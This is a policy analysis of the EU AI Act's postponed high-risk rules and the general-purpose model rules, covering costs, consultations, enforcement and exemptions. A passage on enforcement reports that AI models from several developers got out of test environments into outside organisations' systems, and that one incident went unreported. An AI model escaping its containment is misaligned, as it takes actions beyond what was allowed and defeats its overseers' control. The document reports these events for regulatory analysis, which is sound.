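| Employee who maintains quality management | €62,400 | Already employed |
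| Meeting the five requirements | €29,300 | €29,300 |
| **Yearly costs** | **€91,700** | **€29,300** |
| **Total in the first year** | **€185,000–260,000** | **€66,000–81,000** |

These figures are in 2021 prices and exclude lawyers' fees, so the real cost could be higher. It could also be lower, because the table probably counts some documentation twice and includes a separate information security system, which the researchers expected to become best practice but the Act does not explicitly require. A firm of this size may not need a full-time quality manager. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting all small and medium-sized firms use the simplified quality management then reserved for firms with fewer than ten employees. It estimated that about 7,000 more companies would benefit.

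If the firm has yearly sales of €5 million, compliance would cost about 4 to 5% of sales in the first year if it has no quality management system in place, and about 2% in later years. That is a heavy burden for a start-up that is not yet profitable. A group with €10 billion in sales and 50 high-risk systems of average size would spend about €1.5 million a year to meet the five requirements, or 0.015% of sales, before quality management. As a share of sales, these costs support the view of Julia Elf, the start-up founder who thought bigger companies would "probably be fine".

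In this example, a 16-month delay saves the firm without quality management up to €122,000 in running costs but only postpones its set-up costs. The postponement may be very useful to a start-up that expects to raise money in the meantime, but a company that could not afford the set-up in 2026 for lack of customers may still be unable to afford it in December 2027.

### The Commission's estimate of savings

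In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act that it estimated would save €297.2 to €433.2 million. The accompanying staff paper gives the calculation.

| Measure | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing companies' duty to train staff in AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delaying the high-risk rules | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
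| Supervising more systems at EU level | 62 fewer officials | €3.7 million |
| Simpler documents for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration for exempted systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |

The saving on officials goes to national governments. Without it, companies save at most €429.5 million, the figure Niestadt gives in the Parliament's briefing.

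Staff training accounts for more than half and up to three-quarters of the total, and is unrelated to the delay. The Commission assumed that the training duty costs each company that uses AI an average of €1,000 a year beyond what it would spend anyway. Companies in its survey had reported more, but the Commission chose a lower figure because large companies made up much of the sample. Lowering the figure was reasonable, though the Commission did not show how it calculated the amount. Lawmakers then kept a weaker version of the duty, so companies will not save the full €222.75 million estimated for training. If they saved nothing on training, the total would fall to between €74 million and €210 million.

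The Commission's estimate includes only part of the delay's effect. It counts the extra cost of complying without harmonised standards, but not the money companies save while the rules do not yet apply. To calculate that extra cost, the Commission took its 2021 estimate that the high-risk rules would cost companies €200 to €600 million a year, including verification, and assumed that missing standards would add 34%.

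That 34% comes from a survey of companies in the AI Pact, a scheme whose members promise to follow parts of the Act early. The Commission reported that 20% of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13.33% expected 50 to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20 to 50%. The rest gave no figure. The whole survey had 44 responses, but these percentages fit only 15 or 30 answers to this question, so either three or six companies expected the largest increase.

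The Commission did not explain how it averaged the answers. The result is exactly 34% if one uses the midpoint of each range, 80% for the top group and zero for everyone who gave no figure. Leaving those respondents out would raise the average to about 57% and the saving to €113–340 million. A few different answers could also have lowered the average substantially. The range of €68 to €204 million reflects only the uncertainty in the 2021 baseline, not in the survey.

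Elsewhere in the same paper, the Commission estimates that roughly 7,400 companies provide high-risk systems. Divided among them, the savings from the delay would be about €9,000 to €27,000 per company a year. The estimate of 7,400 excludes companies with fewer than ten employees and assumes that a third of the companies using AI also develop it. The Commission cites no evidence for that assumption.

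The Commission listed this saving as annual, but it can last only until the standards are ready or the rules start to apply. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, so companies will still face the extra cost if the standards are not ready in December 2027.

The Commission relied mainly on its own internal analysis and chose not to prepare a full impact assessment, which might have dealt with some of these problems. Niestadt points out that Parliament had urged the Commission in September 2025 to prepare an impact assessment for every legislative proposal. An agreement between the EU institutions also calls for one, as a general rule, for initiatives in the Commission's work programme.

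Officials could have used an assessment to compare the proposal with a delay for small companies only. They could have estimated from the figures above how much of the saving would go to firms for which it made a real difference. They could also have weighed the savings against the benefits the public would receive later. The European Commission acknowledged that a delay would postpone those benefits and judged this proportionate, but did not estimate their value.

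### What companies told the Commission

The Commission asked companies about the AI Act through several consultations in 2025. The consultations overlapped, and some companies probably answered more than one.

| Consultation | Who answered | Main result on the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation on AI policy, April–June | 230 responses, 90 from companies | 62 respondents from companies developing AI named missing standards, guidance or other tools; 52 named uncertainty about which rules apply |
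| Panel of small firms, September–October | 106 responses, 44 from firms with fewer than ten employees | 30% named uncertainty about which rules apply; 18% named access to standards, guidance or tools |
| AI Pact survey, 16–30 September | 44 responses, about half from companies with more than 750 employees | 75% named unclear requirements and lack of guidance; 52.5% named late standards |
| Call for evidence, September–October | 513 responses, 63% from companies and business associations | A broad majority of business respondents wanted new dates for the high-risk rules |

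Companies of different sizes complained most consistently, across different surveys, that they did not know what the law required of them. The official record also shows that standards and guidance were missing, which makes this complaint more credible.

Answers about money vary far more. In the panel of small firms, the few respondents who estimated their total cost put it at between €150 and €50,000. They listed staff, lawyers and changes to technical systems as their biggest expenses, and ranked certification and monitoring lower. In the AI Pact survey, 54% said that uncertainty about the training duty had cost them extra even though they were already training staff. About 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 17% put it at between €10,000 and €50,000. Judging by the percentages, three companies reported more than €100,000.

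A third of the small firms said templates and toolkits would help them most, while 27% chose a contact point for free advice and 23% chose staff training. The question was about support, so the answers don't show that small firms opposed a delay.

In the call for evidence, businesses that did want new dates disagreed about the method. Some wanted a grace period, usually of one year, in which authorities would not impose penalties. Others wanted the rules to apply only 6 to 24 months after standards were published. Industries including medical devices, machinery, railways and cars asked for separate treatment. The two-year pause the executives requested was therefore at the upper end of what businesses wanted, though waiting for standards could have taken longer.

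None of these samples is representative of European business. The panel of small firms drew 34% of its responses from Greece and 19% each from Poland and Spain, and the published list of main countries does not include Germany. More than a quarter of the responses to the call for evidence came from Belgium, where many European lobby groups have their offices. The call covered all the digital laws the Commission wanted to simplify, and cookie banners and data protection attracted the most comments. The 513 people or organisations that responded therefore did not necessarily give an opinion on the AI Act's timetable.

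People who answer a consultation usually have a strong interest in the result. This selection bias can work in both directions. A company badly affected by the Act is more likely to respond than one that has barely heard of it, which makes the problem look more common than it is. But AI Pact members had volunteered to prepare early, so they may have found compliance easier than others would.

The sponsor also matters because the Commission was already planning to simplify the rules when it ran the autumn surveys, and it asked companies to name their difficulties. The answers can show which difficulties are most common, but not whether a company considers the law worth its cost. Respondents also knew that a high estimate could strengthen the case for relief, and the Commission did not require invoices to support it.

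Surveys by industry groups can have the same problem to a greater degree. *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), from the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE, reports interviews with nine start-ups and small companies that the association chose from the nominees for its Future Unicorn Award. Such interviews can reveal how a particular rule would affect a particular product, but nine companies selected this way are not a sound basis for estimating how many of Europe's AI firms are in trouble.

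Companies seemed less worried about cost before there was a draft law. Renda and colleagues found that up to 84% of the 408 position papers in the Commission's 2020 consultation on its first ideas for AI rules did not explicitly mention cost, while at least 11% mentioned compliance costs. This does not prove that the later complaints were exaggerated, because nobody could calculate the cost of a law that had not yet been drafted.

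None of the results above count the products that companies cancelled or postponed because of the Act, which would be the most direct evidence for the executives' claim. The closest evidence comes from the 2021 study, in which some interviewees said they might avoid making regulated AI systems to save the expense. Intentions stated in interviews are weak evidence, though this one is plausible for a small company that could sell the same technology for an unregulated use.

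### Whether regulation reduces investment and the use of AI

Better evidence on investment comes from the GDPR, an earlier EU law on data protection that has applied since May 2018, because economists could compare companies that had to follow it with others that did not. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States. After the law took effect, young European technology companies received fewer deals and less money relative to American ones.

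*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. These large effects support the general argument that a complicated law can keep small companies out of a market.

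The AI Act is unlikely to cause a wave of departures like the one in the app store. The GDPR affected almost every business that handled personal data, and it applied to old and new products on the same day. The Commission expected the AI Act's high-risk rules to cover only 5 to 15% of AI applications, and existing systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The fall in new apps is more relevant to the AI Act, because a start-up entering a high-risk market has to meet all the requirements before its first sale. The GDPR required no conformity assessment before a product went on sale, so the AI Act could be the bigger obstacle for those few companies.

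The finding about venture capital is harder to apply to the AI Act. Investors may have held back in 2018 only until they understood the new law, and a study of short-run effects can't show whether they came back. If investors reacted the same way to the AI Act, a delay would postpone the fall in investment, not prevent it. A delay would help more if the Commission used the extra time to clarify the rules.

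Academic work on the AI Act itself gives no comparable measurement. Niestadt summarises three papers that reach different conclusions. Luca Holst and colleagues think that some transparency requirements may affect innovation, and want lawmakers to define terms such as "transparency". Yavuz Selim Balcioğlu and colleagues argue that the Act can promote innovation only if it keeps up with technology. Karin Väyrynen and colleagues see the Act as "guardrails, not barriers" and expect it to increase trust in AI. All three arguments are reasonable, but none shows how much investment the high-risk rules would have deterred in 2026, which no one could have observed before the rules applied.

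The executives also worried about companies in other industries that want to use AI but not develop it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 13.5% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, up from 8% in 2023. The share reached 20% in 2025, the year in which the Act's first rules began to apply. Fear of regulation therefore does not seem to have stopped the growth in AI use, though use might have grown faster without the Act.

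The European Commission cites an AI adoption rate of 41% among large companies, three times the average. The high-risk rules cannot directly explain this gap, because they did not yet apply. Large companies have more data, more specialists and more money for experiments, which would give them an advantage under any law. Fear of future rules could still have widened the gap, since small firms find it harder to pay someone to read them.

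In the consultation on AI policy that ended a month before the executives' letter, 29 of the 90 participating companies, about a third, called regulatory uncertainty a barrier to AI. Uncertainty about future legislation was mentioned by 27, and the work of adapting their procedures by 25. A third is significant but not overwhelming for a sample of companies interested enough to respond. A delay can also make uncertainty about future legislation worse, particularly if the law may change in the meantime.

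### What a delay costs companies that had prepared

The postponement became law six days before the original deadline. By then, any company that had prepared on time had paid for most of its preparations, while competitors that had done nothing faced no penalty. Most NGOs that responded to the call for evidence, along with some standards bodies and citizens, warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The European Commission reported this objection but did not include the loss in its table of savings.

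If the firm with the CV-sorting tool had hired its quality manager by August 2026, it would pay roughly €83,000 in salary over the 16 months before the law requires the work. A larger company at the roundtable had 20 people working on the AI Act. At the same salary, they would cost about €1.25 million a year, though presumably not all of them were working on the high-risk rules.

Most of this spending remains useful, because a company will need its technical documentation and test results in December 2027. Testing a recruitment tool for bias can also protect the company from a discrimination claim before then. The lasting loss is mainly a competitive disadvantage against rivals that waited. They kept their money for longer and can read the finished standards before designing their procedures, while the early company may have to revise its own.

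Delay may also keep compliance expensive for longer. Renda and colleagues expected the cost per system to fall as companies gained experience, and assumed the largest improvement would come soon after the law was adopted. Companies will still gain experience if they use the extra time to prepare, but those that wait will start later with no more experience than they have now.

Testing bodies have a similar problem. The researchers warned in 2021 that the cost of training staff and buying equipment could keep small bodies out of the market and make assessments more expensive in the first years. Bodies that have already invested now have to wait longer for their first customers, and those still deciding whether to invest have less reason to hurry. This matters most to makers of medical devices and other products that need an outside check.

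These losses probably did not exceed the immediate relief for other companies. In the Commission's consultation in spring 2025, 77.5% of companies developing AI named the lack of standards and guidance as their main difficulty, so few can have been completely ready a year later. Even banks, which have large compliance departments, welcomed the extra time, Clancy (2026) reported in June in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. From August, banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

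The damage to predictability could last longer, and a second postponement would make it worse. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have learned that waiting would have cost less. If enough companies decide to wait before preparing for December 2027, many will again be unprepared as the date approaches, and that will become an argument for another postponement.

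## What happened under the general-purpose model rules, which were not paused

The rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025, 30 days after the executives' letter. Over the next sixteen months, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, the two signatories of the letter that most clearly build such models, signed the Code of Practice and raised large sums from investors. The Commission could not fine anyone for the first twelve months, and by early December 2026 it had mostly asked questions. These events are good evidence against the most pessimistic predictions about the rules, but they don't show what the rules would cost under strict enforcement.

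### What model providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. A provider must keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities if they ask. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, although it may protect its trade secrets. It must have a copyright policy, including a way to detect when a copyright owner has reserved a work from data mining, as EU law allows. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

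Several of the letter's signatories stand to gain from these rules. Mirakl, for example, builds on other developers' models, and the Act entitles it to documentation from those developers. Since August 2026, such companies have also had a dedicated channel for reporting model providers that break the rules.

The rules are lighter for open models, except those with systemic risk. A provider does not have to prepare the technical file or the information for other companies if it releases the model under a free licence and publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces) and details of its architecture and use. Mistral has released many models openly, so it may have less paperwork than a closed competitor of the same size.

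Providers of the most capable models must also notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and secure both the models and the physical infrastructure behind them. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, chemical or biological incidents and loss of control over the AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

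### The late Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which was meant to turn these duties into practical steps, was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, a week after the letter and 23 days before the duties began. *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (King & Spalding, 2025) reports that thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. The Commission's guidelines on who counts as a provider followed on 18 July. The executives were therefore right that model developers were about to come under the rules and, when the letter was sent, still lacked the promised instructions.

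The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form on which a provider records its model's properties, training data and energy use. Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise to keep their web crawlers away from known piracy sites, to accept complaints from copyright owners and not to get around paywalls when they collect data. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and covers matters such as outside audits and monitoring after release.

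Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 53 lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it gives a presumption of conformity only to those that follow a harmonised standard. King & Spalding had written that signatories would also enjoy a "rebuttable presumption of conformity". The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance another way, and Euronews reported in August 2025 that they could also expect more scrutiny.

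### Who signed

The Commission named 26 companies as the first signatories of its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code and one, Elon Musk's xAI, that had signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission does not explain why the list is shorter. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

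Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not listed as signatories either. All three must still follow the Act itself if they offer their models in the EU, as must xAI for transparency and copyright.

Mistral, Black Forest Labs and the German developer Aleph Alpha signed the whole Code. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices and signed the letter, is not on the list of the Code's signatories, possibly because it doesn't regard its models as general-purpose.

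Mistral's signature does not show that it had changed its mind about a pause. Once the Commission had refused one, the duties applied whether or not a company signed, and the Code was the easiest way to show compliance. But a company is unlikely to promise something it considers impossible or ruinous, so the signatures of two small European developers suggest that they found the Code bearable, at least while nobody was checking compliance.

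### A year of duties without fines

For the first year, nobody checked compliance very closely. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Commission's supervision in that period as "very cooperative". Andreas Mätzler, who wrote it, is a partner in a firm that represents model providers before the EU authorities, so he had reason to notice if supervision had been stricter.

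The year without fines gave developers much of what a short pause would have. A company that launched a new model had almost 13 months between the publication of the Code and the first day the Commission could fine it. The Code was about two months late, but the year without fines more than made up for that delay. For models already on the market in August 2025, the duties begin only in August 2027, when the executives wanted the rules to start for everyone.

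How well companies complied during the year is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes an internal framework that explains how the company's safety practices match the Code. OpenAI published this self-reported account two days before the Commission could start issuing fines. Other providers had apparently done less. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that more than a year after the duty to publish a summary of training data began, the Commission had to approach providers that had not done so. Some of them may have had only older models, for which the summary is not yet compulsory.

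The duty to report incidents was tested in 2026, when AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got out of test environments and into the computer systems of outside organisations. The Commission had published a template in November 2025 showing what a report should contain. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May. The legal duty was evidently not enough to make OpenAI report while the Commission had no power to fine.

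Until August 2026, when it could start requiring providers to let it examine their models, the Commission also relied on providers to grant access voluntarily. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the EU access to its cybersecurity tools, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that point, according to the American radio station KFGO.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, access models for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. A provider can be fined for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the provider what it has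 found and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The "whichever is higher" rule matters to small developers because the provision on general-purpose models lacks the lower maximum that small firms get under the high-risk rules. A firm with annual sales of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million, three-quarters of its sales, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The executives could have made a good case for changing this, but they didn't mention it in their letter, and lawmakers didn't change it in 2026.

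A large fine soon would be surprising, partly because the AI Office is small. According to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politics may also slow enforcement. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

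The Commission nevertheless started quickly. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, each titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler writes. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), or about one for each member of the compliance team. Commission spokesperson Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The Commission did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether Mistral or Black Forest Labs had to answer.

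In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on another incident, from the spring. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the Code gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to people, property or the environment. But nobody had shown that this incident caused such harm, and there is no obvious deadline for reporting an AI that does something its developer did not intend. Outside researchers discovered the incident, which points to a more basic weakness in relying on companies to report incidents, since they may not notice them.

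OpenAI and Anthropic then received questions about how they contain and test their models. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (October 2026), which cites Euronews. Virkkunen said in Dublin that month that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", without naming either company.

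On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

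### Whether the rules reach a model still in testing

If the Commission opens these cases, it will first have to show that the Act applies to them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used solely for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as the law firm CMS's *The AI Act and IP rights* explains. The incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for at least one of them was an internal research model that it never released. On a literal reading, the definition excludes such a model, so its developer has no duty under the Act to assess its risks or report what it did.

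The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Article 55 gives this reading some support. It requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would be odd if the duties began only at release.

The two provisions are consistent if a provider must manage the development risks of models it later sells, while a model that never leaves the laboratory stays outside the Act. On that reading, the Commission's case would be stronger for a model close to release than for a pure experiment. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but it isn't clear how that would get around the definition. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije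 Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment when a product goes on the market.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, some of its powers are poorly suited to such cases. For example, it can't withdraw a model from the market if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company could also reply that it had shut down the model and was using another. Pandit thought regulators should spell out what they may require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

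This dispute supports the executives' complaint that the rules are unclear, and it concerns a point that matters far more than most of the overlaps between the AI Act and other laws. But it is a poor argument for the pause they asked for. They didn't raise the research exemption, and neither a standard nor a code can change a legal definition. Lawmakers could clarify the definition, and had a chance to in the 2026 amendments. Otherwise a case will have to settle the question, and that can happen only if the rules apply.

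### Looking for the predicted damage

Critics of the rules had predicted that foreign developers would keep their models out of the EU and that European developers would lose investors.

Model providers have not left Europe en masse. Mirakl feared in July 2025 that OpenAI or Anthropic might withdraw, but both signed the Code and were still answering the Commission's questions in late 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on 7 August 2025, five days after the rules took effect. In May 2026 it offered cybersecurity tools to European authorities and companies, which also looks more like an attempt to gain European customers than a step towards leaving.

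These examples do not rule out smaller losses. A developer may have launched some models or features in Europe months late, or held back a version without announcing it. Finding out would require comparing launch dates for each model and establishing the reason for each delay, which is difficult because several EU laws can cause delays. Meta, for instance, announced in July 2024 that it would not release its next models for text and images in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The general-purpose rules were then more than a year away, and Meta's dispute was mainly with the data-protection authorities.

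The evidence on investment is stronger. In September 2025, two months after the Commission refused the pause, Mistral announced that it had raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The main investor was ASML, whose chief executive had signed the letter. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, about 80% higher. Black Forest Labs, which had started with $31 million in 2024, announced in December 2025 that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion.

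All these investors knew that the rules applied. ASML put €1.3 billion into Mistral, whose main product had just come under the obligations that ASML's chief executive wanted to postpone. General Catalyst, which organised the letter, took part in Mistral's round in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine. The letter had said that a postponement would send investors "a strong signal", but investors backed these two companies without one.

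Investors may have expected weak enforcement, and the first year would have proved them right. Investors were also putting large sums into AI companies everywhere, so Mistral might have raised even more without the rules. Some of its customers choose it because it is European, an advantage that has little to do with the AI Act. Mistral and Black Forest Labs are also success stories, so their funding doesn't show whether other start-ups decided not to train a model because their founders couldn't afford a lawyer.

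This case refutes the prediction that general-purpose rules without a pause were bound to drive the leading American developers out of Europe or leave Europe's best-known developers without money. But a single case with nothing to compare it to can't be used to measure a moderate effect. If the rules had cut investment in European model developers by a tenth, the funding rounds would look much the same. A better test would compare many European developers with similar ones elsewhere, as economists did for the GDPR, and would have to include a period in which the Commission had imposed some fines.

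### What would have been missing in 2026

The executives' two-year pause would have lasted until August 2027. The table shows what would not have existed in the meantime.

| Duty or power | Actual start | With a two-year pause | What came of it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file, information for other companies, copyright policy, training-data summary | August 2025 | August 2027 | The Commission pursued providers without a summary |
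| Risk assessment, security and incident reports for the most capable models | August 2025 | August 2027 | OpenAI filed one report and failed to file another |
| Power to demand information and examine models | August 2026 | August 2027 at the earliest | Requests to more than 30 companies, and questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| Power to order changes, restrict a model or fine | August 2026 | August 2027 at the earliest | No fine or restriction announced |

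The last two dates could have been even later. The executives did not say whether they wanted to keep the year between the first duties and the first fines. If the pause had kept that gap, the Commission could not have fined a model provider until August 2028.

Some of what happened in 2026 could have happened even if the rules had been paused. The experts would probably have finished the Code, and companies could have signed it as a statement of good intentions. OpenAI might have told the Commission about its incidents to protect its reputation. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States would not have covered the incidents. With the EU rules paused, companies could have decided for themselves whether to disclose them.

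The practical loss from a pause would have been modest by December 2026, because the Commission had not yet made any company change anything. The rules also failed to prevent the incidents. They did give the Commission the right to insist on an answer when it found the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate. Under the pause, it could have asked the same questions in October 2026, but the companies could have declined to reply without having to invoke the research exemption.

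## What a delay leaves unprotected: rights arguments and reported harms

Because the EU postponed the high-risk rules, a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 may never have to meet them, while the same tool first sold in January 2028 must. This exemption for systems already on sale is the best argument against the delay, because its effects can last long after the new deadline. Reported cases of algorithms treating benefit claimants, students and job seekers unfairly are weaker evidence, because those systems were in use years before August 2026 and the original timetable came too late to stop them.

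### The letter of 9 July 2025

Six days after the executives wrote, 43 organisations and nine academics and other experts sent their own letter to the same three commissioners. The organisations included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), the signatories said they "firmly oppose" any attempt to delay or reopen the Act.

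The Commission had already refused a pause, but the signatories were worried about its planned omnibus. They argued that nobody had given credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. They thought simplification of the sustainability laws had gone far beyond its stated aims, and feared that "targeted changes" to digital law would too. The Commission had recently withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, a proposal meant to help people harmed by AI.

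The complaint about evidence was a fair criticism of the executives' letter, though official records later confirmed the letter's claim that standards were late. The fear about the omnibus was partly justified, because the Commission combined the delay with unrelated changes. But reopening the Act also let lawmakers make it stricter in one respect, by banning sexual deepfakes.

The signatories' most serious accusation was that industry was "mainly responsible" for the late standards. If so, companies were asking for relief from a problem they had caused. The signatories cited work on industry's influence over the standards by Corporate Europe Observatory, which was itself a signatory. But influencing the standards does not necessarily mean delaying them, and the early request and late start of the projects explain much of the lost time. Start-ups with nobody on the committee also did not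 slow the work down, even if some other companies did.

The signatories gave no example of a person harmed by AI and did not estimate how much a delay would harm the public. But they asked for a full impact assessment of any proposal. If the Commission had carried one out, the assessment could have provided the evidence missing from both letters.

### The data-protection authorities' opinion

The EU's data-protection authorities took a more moderate position. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. The Commission consulted both on its proposal. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they accepted that some reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control, but they were still "sincerely concerned" about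 the effect on fundamental rights while AI was changing so fast.

They did not ask lawmakers to reject the delay. They suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency, and wanted everyone involved to keep the delay as short as possible. They also doubted that a movable deadline was compatible with legal certainty. Lawmakers chose fixed dates but postponed all the main high-risk duties for companies together.

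The authorities got more of what they wanted on registration. A provider can exempt a product that matches a use in Annex III by concluding that it poses no significant risk. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register these products in the public database. The EDPB and EDPS objected that this would encourage providers to exempt products without proper analysis, and called the saving of €100 per company negligible. Lawmakers kept the registration requirement but reduced the information providers must submit.

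The authorities also warned that the delay would exempt more "legacy" systems, those put on the market before the rules start. They had opposed this exemption since 2021.

### Systems first sold before the deadline

Article 111(2) of the amended Act exempts a system from the high-risk rules if it was already on the market when they started to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Lawmakers explained in recital 39 of the amending law that the decisive date is when the first unit of the system's "type and model" went on sale. EU product law normally applies to each unit separately, but here one lawful sale before the deadline lets the provider keep selling identical copies without a conformity assessment.

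Suppose the firm with the CV-sorting tool sells its first licence in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns the tool. It can sell the same tool to a supermarket chain in 2031, and neither company will have high-risk duties for it, because the exemption covers deployers as well as providers. A competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 must meet all the high-risk requirements before the first sale. Job applicants' protection will depend on which tool an employer bought, and applicants probably won't know which.

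The competitor would also have to pay for compliance. Start-up founders had asked for a pause partly to protect small firms, but a start-up that launches after the deadline will face established rivals that are exempt.

The table shows which tools are exempt under each timetable, assuming that nobody significantly redesigns them and that the executives' pause would also have moved the exemption's cut-off.

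| Recruitment tool first sold | Original timetable (2 August 2026) | Adopted delay (2 December 2027) | Two-year pause (August 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| November 2027 | Must comply | Exempt | Exempt |
| January 2028 | Must comply | Must comply | Exempt |

The delay therefore exempts another 16 months' worth of new Annex III systems. For medical devices and other Annex I products, it exempts another two years' worth, although their rules were delayed by only one year. The original cut-off for both was 2 August 2026, a year before the Annex I rules were to start. The cut-off for Annex I products is now 2 August 2028, the day their rules start. Software for reading medical scans first sold in March 2027 would originally have had to comply that August, but is now exempt.

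Systems intended for public authorities get only a temporary exemption. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, a date that lawmakers left unchanged in 2026, but the delay lets more systems wait until then. For example, a benefits agency that starts using a new scoring system in January 2027 has 43 months to comply, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply immediately.

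Many exemptions may not last long. Software companies update their products often, and replacing the language model inside a recruitment tool could well count as a significant change. But the provider is the first to decide whether a change is significant, and it has a financial reason to avoid changes that would end the exemption, possibly including a redesign that would make the tool fairer. It also has a reason to rush an unfinished product onto the market before December 2027. Nobody has counted how many systems will benefit from the exemption.

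### Sweden: parents suspected of benefit fraud

In 2013, Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, began using machine learning to score benefit applicants for the risk of fraud. A high score triggered an investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained data on one of the agency's models, which scored parents claiming an allowance for staying home with a sick child. The agency had refused their requests for three years, so they got the data from its supervisory body.

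The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, among people who had made no mistake in their applications, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be wrongly flagged. People with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely as those with a Swedish one, and people without a degree were more than three times as likely as graduates.

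Results for some groups differ on other measures of fairness. When the model flagged people with a foreign background, it was right 1.2 times as often as when it flagged people with a Swedish background. An agency that mainly wants to find mistakes could call this a success, but an innocent parent under investigation would not. The result for women is clearer, because they made no more mistakes than men in the random sample and the model was slightly less accurate when it flagged them.

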